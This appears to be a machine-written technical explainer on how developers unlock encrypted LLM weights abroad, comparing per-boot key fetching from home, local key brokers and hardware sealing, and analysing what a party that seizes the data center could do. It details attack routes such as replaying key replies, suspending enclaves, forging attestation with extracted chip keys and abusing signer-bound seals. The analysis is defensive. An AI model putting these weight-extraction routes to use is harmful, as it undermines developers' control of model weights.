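# Local Key Brokers and Sealed Keys versus Fetching Model-Weight Keys at Every Boot

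## How encrypted model weights are unlocked in a data center abroad

The weights of a large language model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that a computer needs in memory to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company that runs its own model in another country (the developer) stores them there in encrypted form, and the machines decrypt them only when they load the model. The developer can supply the decryption key in three ways. It can tie the key to the individual machines, which engineers call sealing. It can leave the key with a key broker, a program inside the facility that releases keys to machines that pass a check. Or it can keep the key in its home country and release it across the border every time a machine starts. Users would notice little difference on a normal day, but the choice matters when someone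 takes over the building and cuts the developer off, because some of these arrangements let the machines keep decrypting the weights without the developer's help.

### Two keys for one file

Envelope encryption means encrypting data with one key and then encrypting that key with another. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which makes a file W of one terabyte. The developer generates a random 32-byte key k and encrypts the file with it:

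C = Enc(k, W)

Here k is the weight key (the general term is data encryption key). A key store then encrypts k under a second key K, the wrapping key, or key encryption key:

w = Enc(K, k)

The developer deletes its unencrypted copy of k and ships C and w to the facility together. To run the model, a machine there must have the key store decrypt w to recover k, then use k to decrypt C and recover W.

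Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends shipping w alongside the file, because w is useless without K, and K never leaves the key store. The two layers are needed partly because of the file's size. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so sending it the whole terabyte would take about 15 million requests, while k fits into one. The developer then has to control only 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, and can keep the file on a disk it does not trust.

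Once k has left the key store, K no longer protects the file that k encrypts. The developer can make every copy of w useless by destroying K, but it cannot take back a k that a machine already holds in memory or has saved to disk.

### Enclaves and attestation

Disk encryption doesn't protect weights in use, because a processor needs them in plain form to compute with them. On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones) can read all of memory. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, prevents this. On current server CPUs, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor gives each one its own temporary key, according to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory,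 so a host that dumps the memory gets ciphertext. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that the memory keys are lost when the enclave shuts down. A restarted enclave therefore has neither the weights nor the weight key, and "boot" here means a start from that state.

Models run on GPUs, so an enclave that covered only the CPU would leave the weights exposed. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave. The CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them, but the weights, unlike data in a CPU enclave, sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind a firewall that keeps the host out of the protected region. Gu and colleagues tested that firewall by reading the whole 16 MB space of control registers on two H100s, one with the protection on and one with it off. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA had not explained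 publicly what they are for. The researchers found no way to reach the weights through these fields, but outsiders have to trust much of the design without being able to check it.

A terabyte of weights does not fit on one GPU, and at the time of that study NVIDIA had disabled the protection for several H100s working together. Its newer Blackwell systems extend it to as many as eight GPUs with encrypted links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reviewed public documentation in early 2026 and found on-chip enclaves only on NVIDIA's accelerators, not on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a workaround for chips without enclaves, in which a small trusted program decrypts the weights in a separate virtual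 machine and passes them to the accelerator. For now, Anthropic relies on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A seizure removes that security, so the new host could probably get the weights on those chips whatever the developer did with the key.

Attestation lets a remote party distinguish an enclave from an ordinary program. The hardware produces a signed report on what it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists the report's contents as measurements of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code, plus an identifier for the platform. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, so changing one byte of the code changes it completely. Google's *sevsnp.proto* sets out the report format for AMD's server chips, in which the measurement takes 48 bytes and another 64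 bytes are available for data the enclave supplies. The signing key can be derived from secrets unique to the chip, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. The GPU signs its own report, which covers its identity, firmware measurements and security settings. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU reports together, because trust in the GPU's enclave depends on the CPU's.

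The key cannot be built into the enclave's program, because the host can read the program and extract any key inside it. The enclave therefore starts with public code and empty memory, and the key has to be sent from outside to a machine that belongs to somebody else. The key store can rely only on the attestation report to distinguish the approved program, which decrypts the weights and runs the model, from one that the host wrote to reveal the key.

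None of this identifies who controls the building. A machine produces as good a report after it changes hands as it did before. A developer that knows which chips were in the lost facility can use their identifiers to refuse them the key, but only if the developer still decides whether to release it.

### The exchange, and three places for the key store

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, gives a four-step reference design for releasing the key.

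1. A key store outside the enclave holds the weight key or, with envelope encryption, the wrapping key.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted channel to the key store. The host's own programs carry the traffic, since the enclave has no other way out.
3. The enclave sends its attestation report, which includes an ephemeral public key: one that the enclave has just generated for this exchange. With envelope encryption it sends the wrapped weight key too.
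4. The key store checks the report, unwraps the weight key, encrypts it under the ephemeral public key and sends it back.

The public key has to be inside the report. If it were sent separately, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key and decrypt the reply. The hardware's signature on the report also covers the key, so only the enclave that made the report can read the reply. The host can still block the exchange at step 2.

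The version that Bartock and colleagues built for an encrypted AI model follows the same outline with more checkpoints. An outside service run by Intel evaluates the report and issues a token. A key broker compares the token with its list of approved values, and a separate key management system then applies a policy of its own before it gives up the key. The full protocol matters most when the key store is far away, but nothing in the four steps requires distance. The NIST draft even supplies the network address to use if the broker runs on the same virtual machine as the model. (The demonstration still has to contact Intel over the internet.)

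The developer must decide separately where to put the key store, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places. The first is the key management service of the cloud provider that hosts the model, used through the developer's own account. They call this the most convenient option, but they show that an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can edit one access policy to gain decryption rights, then unwrap the key without touching an enclave. The second is a server that the developer builds and owns elsewhere. An attacker can then no longer get the key by editing the provider's access policy, but the server has to be reached over an outside network, and the developer has to take on the difficult engineering of protecting the keys and validating the reports itself. The third is inside the enclave, next to the model. The key then never leaves protected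 memory, but some enclaves have no storage that survives a restart, and a key store in one of those has to stay on permanently.

These three places do not match the three designs one to one. The design that fetches the key at every boot uses the second place, with the developer's key service outside the host country. Every time an enclave starts, it has to complete the four steps across the border before it can read any weights.

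A local broker places the key store inside the facility. In its strictest form, the broker is an enclave that keeps running and carries out the four steps with nearby machines. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model's owner loads its keys into a key management system on the customer's premises.

Sealing lets an enclave keep the weight key across reboots. The enclave encrypts the weight key under another key, which only the same machine running the same code can derive again, and writes the result to disk. After it first receives the key, that machine can boot without contacting any key store.

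The cloud provider's service could fall on either side, depending on which country its servers are in and who can give orders to the people who run them.

In a facility abroad, following the strictest security advice puts the encryption key inside the building that the developer might lose. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* asks for the key to stay within an enclave if a model needs protection against capable states, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this as effectively requiring the third place. The advice is meant to prevent theft, and it makes sense for that purpose.

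### The seizure

Suppose that a state or an armed group seizes the facility, or that the operator turns against its customer. Whoever then has physical control is called the host. The host has the machines, the disks holding C and w, the operators' passwords and administrator accounts, the power supply and every network cable. After a moment called the cut, no messages pass between the facility and the developer, because the developer is unreachable or refuses to answer. The enclave hardware is intact at first but may not stay intact for long. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) from what the design protects against, and a host with a building full of machines has enough to ruin a few in the attempt.

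Pattern Labs and Anthropic already assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the enclave, and elsiejang1 points out that the same architecture suits countries where the state might compel local staff to cooperate. NVIDIA trusts the platform's operator for availability and offers no defense if the operator shuts the service down, because stopping the service is usually treated as a hostile host's attack on its users. After a seizure, however, the host wants the service to continue and the developer wants it to stop. The developer's only remaining option is to withhold the key, which helps only where a machine still has to request it.

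The host might want three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

The host might want to keep the current copies of the model running. These already have the weights in memory, and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Cutting the link therefore doesn't stop them under any of the three designs, unless the developer has written the enclave's program to check in periodically and shut down when it gets no answer. The host may still be unable to use a running copy. Anthropic has floated the idea of a loader that runs the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier, so a host that couldn't produce those signatures couldn't get the model to process its requests. The developer could build this restriction into the enclave's program wherever the key is kept.

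The host might want to read the weights in the clear. This would gain it the most, since it could then run the model on any hardware, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The main obstacles are the enclave's hardware and the approved program, which is built not to output weights or keys. The choice of design also matters, but mostly indirectly, because it affects how many machines hold the key and how long an attacker can work on them. The exception is a key store in the building that is protected only by software policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever hosts such a store is technically able to bypass the policies and decrypt, in which case the enclaves around it give little protection. The host can also keep the encrypted files and wait for a way to break the encryption, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a separate risk.

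The host might instead want to start new copies of the model, and this is the aim that the choice of design directly affects. The host can benefit without seeing the weights, because the approved program will load the model for anyone who can boot it and get it the key. The host also needs new copies to keep the model running. After a crash, a software update or a power supply failure, a copy has to start again from empty memory, so a host that cannot start copies will sooner or later have none running. The enclave needs the weight key again at each boot, and where the developer left the key determines whether the enclave can get it without the developer.

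## Fetching the key from abroad at every boot

Under this design the facility stores nothing that could decrypt the weights, so each boot needs a reply from the developer's key service abroad.

In May 2026, NVIDIA released software that can work this way, as part of a reference architecture for companies that run another firm's proprietary model on their own machines. Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to servers, starts each copy of the model in a new enclave, which requests the key from a key broker. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* identifies the broker as Trustee, an open-source project. A customer can run Trustee inside its own cluster or elsewhere, so the same software can also serve as a local broker. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a blank for the location. For the key to come from abroad, the developer itself has to run Trustee on servers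 outside the host country. A cloud provider's key service with servers inside the country would not meet this requirement.

### The exchange, message by message

The four-step outline given earlier left out how the key service knows that a report is new, and what it compares the report with. Slides by Samuel Ortiz and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* give the order of Trustee's messages:

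1. The enclave contacts the key service, which replies with a nonce n, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave generates a public key pk and a private key sk, and sk never leaves its memory. It asks the processor for an attestation report containing a hash of n and pk. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
3. The enclave sends both reports and pk to the key service.
4. The key service checks the manufacturers' signatures and looks for its nonce. It compares the measurements with its reference values, a list of the measurements it accepts, and then applies the developer's release policy.
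5. If everything matches, the key service returns a signed token. The enclave presents the token and names the key it wants.
6. The key service encrypts the weight key k under pk and sends it.

In symbols, the processor's report R and the final reply r are

R = Sign(m, id, H(n, pk))

r = Enc(pk, k)

where m is the measurement of the enclave's code, id identifies the platform and H is a hash function. The enclave recovers k from r with sk. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee refuses any request that comes without valid evidence.

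Whoever writes the list of reference values decides which programs get the key. In NVIDIA's twelve-step version of the flow, the software vendor and the platform's operator register these values. That is reasonable when the operator is a cooperative customer, but an operator that can add to the list could approve its own program that prints out k. A developer worried about a seizure should keep sole control of the list. NVIDIA's division of responsibilities allows this, because the model's owner defines the approved measurements. The same document excludes a compromised key-release administrator from the threats the architecture protects against, so a server abroad helps less if one of its administrators lives in the host country.

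The developer may also depend on other companies for step 4. When Intel's verification service checks a CPU and its GPUs together, it forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. If there is a long delay, the nonce can expire, and the enclave then has to start again. Intel can instead use a local program to check the GPU evidence, but that program still gets its reference data and certificate status from NVIDIA. A boot can therefore fail even when the facility and the developer are working normally.

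### Why a recorded reply is useless at the next boot

The host carries all of this traffic and can record it. After the cut, it might start a new enclave, impersonate the key service and replay an old reply.

NVIDIA cites the nonce as the protection against replay. The key service rejects evidence that contains an old nonce, so nobody can obtain the key by resending a captured report. After the cut, the key service no longer takes part and the host can send the enclave any nonce, so it is the enclave's ephemeral key that stops the host.

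Suppose an enclave boots on Monday with the key pair (pk₁, sk₁) and receives r₁ = Enc(pk₁, k), which the host saves. On Friday, after the cut, the host restarts the machine, and the new enclave generates a different pair (pk₂, sk₂). The host gives the new enclave r₁, but decrypting r₁ requires sk₁, which was lost with the memory of Monday's enclave. The host can't produce a fresh reply either, because computing Enc(pk₂, k) requires k.

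All this assumes that the enclave picks its keys unpredictably. A host that controlled the enclave's random numbers could make Friday's enclave regenerate Monday's key pair, and r₁ would work. The enclave's program therefore has to take its randomness from the processor and never from the host.

According to a copy of Trustee's specification, *KBS Attestation Protocol*, an enclave that has already attested can request keys again during the same session without sending new evidence. This doesn't help a host after the cut, since only the key service can answer such a request.

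A host that records the replies could use them to recover k much later. Public-key encryption protects each reply, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break the kinds in common use, though probably not the symmetric encryption on the weights file. A single recorded reply would then be enough to recover k. A developer that wants to prevent this can use a quantum-resistant method in step 6, but it has to do so from the first boot, because it can't withdraw a reply the host has already recorded.

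### When nobody answers

NVIDIA requires implementations to fail closed. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* states this rule for evidence, policies or certificates that do not match, which doesn't quite cover the cut, because the cut produces no response to check. The acceptance tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* do cover it. If the key broker or the key store behind it has an outage, the expected result is that the workload "fails closed with an actionable error". If the model's owner disables a key, decryption must fail at startup, and the service must not continue on stale access. NVIDIA sets the same tests for installations that run virtual machines without Kubernetes. Installers should check for these outcomes, and NVIDIA doesn't report how often real installations achieve them.

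After the cut, an enclave without k can't decrypt the weights, however its code handles a timed-out request. It could fail open only if it could reach another copy of k, and in this design the developer leaves none in the building. A badly written program could break this protection by saving k to disk when it first receives it, which is one reason NVIDIA requires installations to keep model keys out of storage visible to the host.

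NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator restart, delete or replace a copy to restore service, but none of these actions gives the operator an unencrypted key. After the cut, a host that restarts a working copy loses it.

So the cut stops every later boot, but not the enclaves that already hold the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* describes an emergency procedure that stops key release and records who ordered it and why, but it has no step for copies already running. A host that plans its seizure can exploit this by booting the model on every suitable machine while the key service still releases keys. A sudden jump in requests might make the developer suspicious, but someone has to be watching for it and have the authority to refuse them.

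### Making running copies ask again

One remedy is to give each release of the key an expiry date, as the Weight Custody Manifest does. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE published this open, preliminary standard in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it is meant to let a model's builder decide when and where others can decrypt the weights after they leave the builder's servers.

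The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the program measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The developer and a custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it. The custodian's key broker stores the identity of the manifest it trusts, because otherwise a requester could supply its own policy, validly signed by someone else. Key release then works much as it does in Trustee. The broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the CPU evidence and, if the policy requires it, the GPU evidence, and then encrypts the weight key to an ephemeral key inside the enclave.

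The standard also requires the running program to renew its authorization at a set interval after the key is released, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. If the authorization lapses, the program must stop serving requests and wipe its key. With the custodian abroad, the cut would then end the running copies too, after a delay that the developer chose in advance. The host might be able to keep the renewals coming if the custodian were inside the seized building.

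The enclave must carry out this shutdown itself, with nobody outside to check. It needs a clock that the host can't slow down, and it must erase the key from real memory. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in the Python reference code doesn't prove that the key has been erased. The enclave must also erase the decrypted weights, because a program that erased k but left a terabyte of unencrypted weights in GPU memory could still run the model.

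*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace run by Manifold Labs that rents servers from anonymous owners and assumes that any of them might be hostile. Each server runs an enclave with an encrypted disk, and a small agent fetches the disk key from a remote broker early in every boot. If attestation fails, the launch halts and the disk stays encrypted. After booting, the enclave has to attest again about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time, to remain eligible for work from the marketplace. A host that has seized the server for its own use doesn't need that work, so the repeated checks would stop it only if the enclave also lost its key when it missed one.

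OPAQUE's public test suite contains 91 checks in four levels, of 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks. They cover manifest signatures, the conditions for releasing a key, key handling while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. All of them test the logic of the reference code against made-up certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration is further from a real deployment, since it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

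Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE claims to have run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That would be better evidence that key release works on real hardware, though the claim comes from the company that wrote the standard. Passing the 91 checks shows that the code makes the right decision about a request, but not that an enclave on a seized machine would wipe its key on time.

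Help Net Security also points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Such an attacker could forge an attestation report containing its own public key, and a key service that accepted the report would send it k. This is a serious weakness while the link is up. After the link is cut, a forged report is useless under per-boot release because it can't reach a key service. The host would have to attack an enclave that still had k or the weights in memory.

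### What counts as a boot

A restart that leaves k or the decrypted weights in memory doesn't require the key service, so it doesn't count as a boot here, even if the operator logs it as one. NVIDIA's runbook covers server reboots, pod restarts, pod rescheduling and GPU resets, which don't all clear the same memory. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes starts a program, and in this architecture each pod gets its own enclave.

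When the guest (the virtual machine that forms the enclave) restarts, the new guest has to fetch k from abroad. The same happens when the server it runs on reboots, or when Kubernetes replaces a pod with one on another server.

If only the model-serving program crashes and the guest keeps running, whether the program must fetch k again depends on how the developer wrote the software. A helper process in the guest may still hold k, or the guest may have kept the decrypted weights in its main memory. In either case, the restarted program can load the model without contacting anyone. The developer can prevent this by making the software erase k after decrypting the weights and keep no spare copy of the weights. Every crash of the program then requires a new fetch, just as a boot does, which is safer after a cut but inconvenient at other times.

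A GPU reset raises the same issue. It clears the weights from the GPU but not the guest's main memory. If k is still there, the guest can set up a new encrypted session with the GPU, decrypt the file again and resume. GPUs fail often enough for this to be useful to a host.

The host can avoid the key service completely by suspending the enclave, giving the guest no processor time until it resumes weeks later. As long as the power stays on, the processor keeps the memory key and the GPU keeps the weights, so the guest resumes with everything it had. Saving a guest to disk is harder for the host, because the saved memory is encrypted under a key that the processor discards when the guest ends. Hibernation by the guest's own operating system is a greater concern, because it may write the guest's memory, including k, to a disk that the host can read. The developer should therefore leave hibernation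 out of the approved program.

Live migration means moving a running virtual machine to another server without restarting it. Intel and AMD have both specified ways to do this for enclaves, using trusted helper software that transfers the memory in encrypted form. The key moves with the memory, so the new server never contacts the key service. The host can therefore take a failing server out of use without losing the copy on it, though it doesn't gain an extra copy. This is probably impractical for large models at present, because the GPUs' contents would have to move too. The developer can also rule it out, because the attestation report shows whether a guest permits migration and the key service can refuse any guest that does.

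In the marketplace that Patidar and colleagues describe, the broker tries to tie each enclave to a place by recording the internet address from which the enclave first attested and refusing later requests from any other address. This makes it harder for an owner to copy the encrypted disk and boot it elsewhere. It does less against an enclave that moves while running, which would keep its key at least until its next check. A host that relayed the traffic through the old address might pass that check. In a seizure the machines may not move at all, and then the developer would learn nothing from the address.

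This design is weakest when a running node can pass its key or weights to a new one. Operators of large clusters have good reason to want this, since copying a terabyte from a neighboring machine can be faster than reading it from storage and decrypting it. But one surviving enclave could then start copies on every approved machine in the building. To do this safely, the enclave would have to check the new node's attestation and encrypt k for it, as a key broker does. A developer that allows this has built a local broker, perhaps without noticing, and the cut no longer stops new copies.

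This shouldn't happen by accident. NVIDIA's guide to secure AI operations rules out passing GPU memory handles, the references that let one program use another's GPU memory, outside the protected boundary. A developer would have to write the transfer into the approved program. Attestation wouldn't detect it because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, an approved program with an export function still has that function after it attests. Developers would be most tempted to do this when one copy of the model spans several machines, since the obvious way to start it is for one machine to fetch the key and hand it to the others. Strict per-boot release requires each machine to fetch the key for itself.

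### The precedent in disk encryption

System administrators faced a milder form of this problem before enclaves were common. A server with an encrypted disk needs a key at every boot, and typing passphrases by hand across a data center is tedious. In the 2010s, Red Hat engineers developed Tang, a small server that helps other machines recover their disk keys over the network. Those machines run a client program called Clevis, which sends the requests to Tang.

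The exchange uses elliptic-curve arithmetic, in which anyone can multiply a public point G by a secret number but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. The Tang server has a secret s and publishes S = sG. At setup, Clevis picks a random number a and computes

A = aG

D = aS = asG

It uses D to encrypt the disk's key. Then it saves A and S on the disk and erases a and D. At each boot it picks a new random number e, and the two machines exchange one message each way:

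Clevis sends X = A + eG

Tang returns Y = sX = sA + seG

Clevis subtracts eS, which equals seG, to get sA = saG = D, and can now unlock the disk. Tang never learns D, because eG masks A in the message it receives. Someone who records X and Y can't compute D without e, which Clevis discards, so a recorded reply is as useless here as it is with an enclave's ephemeral key.

Tang doesn't authenticate clients, though. It requires no password or attestation, and it will multiply any point that anyone sends. The protection depends entirely on where the server is and who can reach it. A thief who carries a disk out of the building can't unlock it without reaching the Tang server, but someone who takes over the whole building gets the server too. The host can then switch the machines on without breaking into the Tang server or learning s. Clevis sends its usual request, Tang responds, and the disks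 unlock as they did the day before.

If the Tang server were abroad, the cut would work, because no disk could unlock at its next boot without a reply from the server. Before the cut, however, a host could still copy A from the disk and run its own program to recover the key with the server's help. The early-boot agent that Patidar and colleagues describe does the same job as Clevis, but it has to prove what it is running before the broker releases anything. This attestation would keep the host's own programs from getting the key, even from a broker in the same building, but that broker would still release the key to the approved program, no matter who now runs the building.

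## Sealing the key to the machine

Whoever controls the place where a key broker runs can keep it running. With sealing, a machine needs the broker only for its first boot, because on later boots the machine's own processor can compute the key that unlocks the weight key k.

### A key that the processor computes again

The manufacturer puts a random secret u into each processor, where software can't read it. When an enclave requests a sealing key, the processor mixes u with what it has recorded about that enclave:

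K = KDF(u, m, v)

Here m is the measurement of the enclave's code and v is its security version number, a counter that the developer raises when a release fixes a security flaw. KDF is a key derivation function, which always gives the same key for the same inputs and an unrelated key if any input changes. Nobody can work out u from K. The processor fills in m itself, so a program can't obtain another program's key by claiming that program's measurement.

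K serves as the wrapping key in envelope encryption, but nobody has to store it. The enclave computes w = Enc(K, k), saves w and discards K.

Take one machine and a first release of the program, with measurement m₁ and version number 1.

1. **First boot.** The disk holds the encrypted weights but no sealed key. The enclave attests to the developer's key service abroad and receives k. It then requests K₁ = KDF(u, m₁, 1) from the processor, writes w₁ = Enc(K₁, k) to disk and loads the model. When the power goes off, k and K₁ disappear and w₁ stays.
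2. **Second boot.** The link abroad is down. The processor measures the same program, arrives at m₁ again and computes the same K₁. The enclave decrypts w₁, recovers k and loads the model without sending a message to anyone.
3. **Software update.** The developer ships a second release, with measurement m₂ and version number 2. The processor now computes K₂ = KDF(u, m₂, 2), which doesn't decrypt w₁. The enclave has to ask the key service for k once more, and then it writes w₂ = Enc(K₂, k).

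Copying w₁ to another server achieves nothing, because that server has a different u.

The third step is a nuisance for anyone who updates often, so some processors offer a second formula. It replaces m with g, a hash of the public key that verifies the developer's signature on its releases:

K = KDF(u, g, v)

Both releases carry the same signature, so g doesn't change. The processor also lets an enclave request keys for version numbers below its own. The second release can therefore request KDF(u, g, 1), open the old file and seal k again under KDF(u, g, 2), all without a network. The first release can't request the key for version 2, which stops an outdated program from opening files that a newer one sealed. (If the host has kept the old file, the old program can still open that.)

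### What the platforms offer

The oldest of these mechanisms in common use, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM, works a little differently. A TPM is a small security chip, or firmware that does the same job, and version 2.0 is standard on servers. Instead of deriving a key for each program, it encrypts a short secret under a storage key that never leaves the chip and attaches a condition for releasing it. While the machine starts, each piece of boot software measures the next one and passes the result x to the TPM, which updates a register:

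R_new = H(R_old ‖ x)

H is again a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything that ran and the order in which it ran. The TPM unseals the secret only if the registers match the condition. The condition can name exact register values or accept any values signed by a particular key, so the secret can again be tied to either specific code or a signer.

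A TPM alone doesn't protect a weight key well. It measures how the whole machine started, and it releases the key into ordinary memory, which someone with physical access may be able to read. Many companies accept this for disk encryption, where they worry about a stolen disk or laptop. A host with the whole machine and plenty of time is harder to defend against, so the developer needs a seal that releases k only into an enclave.

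Intel's SGX, which protects a single process, does this. An SGX enclave gets its sealing key with one processor instruction, which lets it select whether the key is tied to its exact code or its signer. The two formulas above simplify SGX's derivation, which also includes a product number, the security version of the processor's firmware and a value called the owner epoch. The machine's owner can change the owner epoch to make all earlier seals useless. SGX can't hold a large model on a protected GPU, because NVIDIA's GPU protection works with enclaves that are whole virtual machines. It can still run a small program that manages keys, such as a key broker that seals its own records.

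AMD's SEV-SNP protects whole virtual machines. A guest can request a derived key from a security processor on the chip, and the Linux kernel documentation gives sealing as one use for it. The guest chooses which values enter the derivation, and these can include its launch measurement, its security version, its policy, the firmware version and some identifiers. If the developer's program leaves out the measurement, a different guest on the same chip may be able to derive the same key, including one that the host wrote. The identifiers don't replace a signer, since the party that launches the guest supplies them. The guest also chooses between a root secret that belongs to the chip and one that a migration helper provides. The helper's secret can follow a guest to another server, so a developer that wants to tie k to one machine has to use the chip's secret.

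The current design of TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, includes a sealing key. In the May edition of the *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification*, Intel (2026) describes a function that a guest can use to request a persistent key. Intel's documentation page lists that edition as the latest finished version. Intel (2025) already had a section on sealing in the September edition of its TDX module specification. *Loose SEAL*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots about work done with Andrew Miller, describes sealing as "notably absent" from TDX, which is out of date as a description of the design.

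The function is optional, though. The TDX module, the Intel software that manages these guests, has a feature flag that shows whether sealing is available, and Intel warns in its specification that future products may lack the interfaces described there. A developer should check the flag on the servers it plans to use. The host's hypervisor normally turns sealing on when it creates a guest, and a guest can turn it on for itself if the hypervisor didn't.

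The specification lets the guest choose which measurements go into the key, and this too is easy to get wrong. TDX records the guest's initial contents in one register while the hypervisor builds it. Four more registers, which work like a TPM's, record what the guest loads afterwards, such as its operating system. If the initial contents are only standard virtual firmware and the developer ties the key to the first register alone, the host could start the same firmware, load an operating system of its choice and request the same key. The key therefore has to depend on the later registers as well. The program also has to request it at the same point in every boot, because each new measurement in those registers changes the key.

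On TDX servers without the function, *Loose SEAL* gets a key from SGX, which the same processors support. A small SGX enclave runs beside the TDX guest. The guest requests its key through the same kind of attested exchange it would use with a key service, but the enclave also compares platform identifiers to check that both are on the same machine. The enclave derives the key from its own sealing key and the guest's measurements, and returns it with its own report, so the guest can check where the key came from. The enclave stores nothing, and the same guest gets the same key each time.

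The proof of concept works only on machines that the user controls directly, since a cloud customer can't ensure that the two enclaves run on the same processor. When a reader asked what sealing was good for, one of the developers mentioned saving data locally without relying on a trusted party, such as a developer, to hold the disk keys. This makes sense for blockchain software, whose users don't want to depend on its developers. But it is a risk for a company worried about a seizure, because a seized machine could unlock its disk without a key from outside.

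Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no sealing key, meaning no secret that a later enclave with the same code could derive again to decrypt a saved file. An enclave therefore has to attest to a key store, usually Amazon's own key management service, every time it starts. People tend to say that Nitro Enclaves can't keep a secret across restarts because they have no persistent storage, but an enclave could save the encrypted key on the disk of the virtual machine that launched it and retrieve it later.

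NVIDIA GPUs do not appear to offer users a sealing key. They have built-in secrets that they use to sign attestation reports, but NVIDIA documents no call that lets a customer encrypt data to a particular GPU and recover it after a reset. A GPU server therefore seals k to its CPU. The host can replace a failed GPU and still unseal k, but the model loads only if the new GPU's report passes the approved program's check. If that check requires a current certificate status from NVIDIA, a sealed machine still needs a connection to NVIDIA, though not to the developer.

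Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, shows what sealing to an accelerator could look like. The design is for small devices in which the processor and the AI accelerator share memory, and nobody has built the chip yet. Each device has a public key pk and a private key in its fuses. The developer prepares a file B at home:

B = Enc(pk, k ‖ h)

where h is the hash of a code-signing certificate. At each load, a secure part of the chip decrypts B, checks that the program requesting the key was signed under that certificate, and places k in the decryption circuit without ever writing it to shared memory. This differs from the derivations above, because the developer can seal k to a device that it has never contacted, as long as it has the device's certificate. The consequence for a seizure is the same, since the chip does the whole check alone. A data center GPU with this feature would keep opening its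 copy of the weights for anyone who had the GPU and a signed program.

### "Sealed secrets" in Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes programs inside enclaves, has a feature called sealed secrets. A Confidential DevHub tutorial for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, describes a sealed secret of this kind as a pointer to a value in Trustee, the same key broker that NVIDIA uses. The sealed secret itself contains no secret, so the feature differs from the sealing described here despite its name.

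The tutorial's example uses a fraud-detection program and an encrypted dataset. An administrator stores the dataset's key in Trustee, which runs in a trusted cluster, and puts a pointer to it in the untrusted cluster where the program will run. When the program's enclave starts, software inside it reads the pointer, attests to Trustee and fetches the key. The program can then read the key from a folder as if it had always been there. An attacker with access to the untrusted cluster can change the pointer. According to the tutorial, if Trustee's policies are strict enough, the attacker can at worst point it to something that doesn't exist or that Trustee refuses to release.

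Trustee's log for the example shows three successful requests in 19 seconds. The enclave fetches a policy on which program images may run, then the public key for checking the image's signature, and then the key to the data. So in this setup, even a program with its decryption key on the local disk would fail to start if Trustee were unreachable.

After the cut, a machine with a hardware seal continues to unlock the weights, but a machine with sealed secrets stops at its next boot if Trustee is abroad. If Trustee is in the building, that machine continues too. When a supplier describes a machine as "sealed", a developer can find out which kind of sealing it uses by disconnecting it from the network and restarting it.

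### What the binding lets a host do

The host can't create a seal by itself, because it never sees k. When the developer writes the approved program, it decides whether to allow sealing and what the seal depends on.

Suppose the host alters the program to print k to the screen. If the seal depends on the exact code, the altered program has a new measurement, so the processor derives a different key and the sealed file doesn't open. If the seal depends on the signer, the alteration invalidates the developer's signature. The host can sign the altered program with its own key, but then g changes and the file still doesn't open.

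A seal to exact code opens only for that build, while a seal to a signer opens for every build the developer has signed for that product with a high enough version number. Those builds may include a test build that writes detailed logs, or an old release with a flaw that the developer fixed without raising the number, and the host needs to find only one. If the host got the signing key, through theft or from an employee under pressure, it could sign a program written to give up the weights. A stolen signing key wouldn't open an existing file sealed to exact code.

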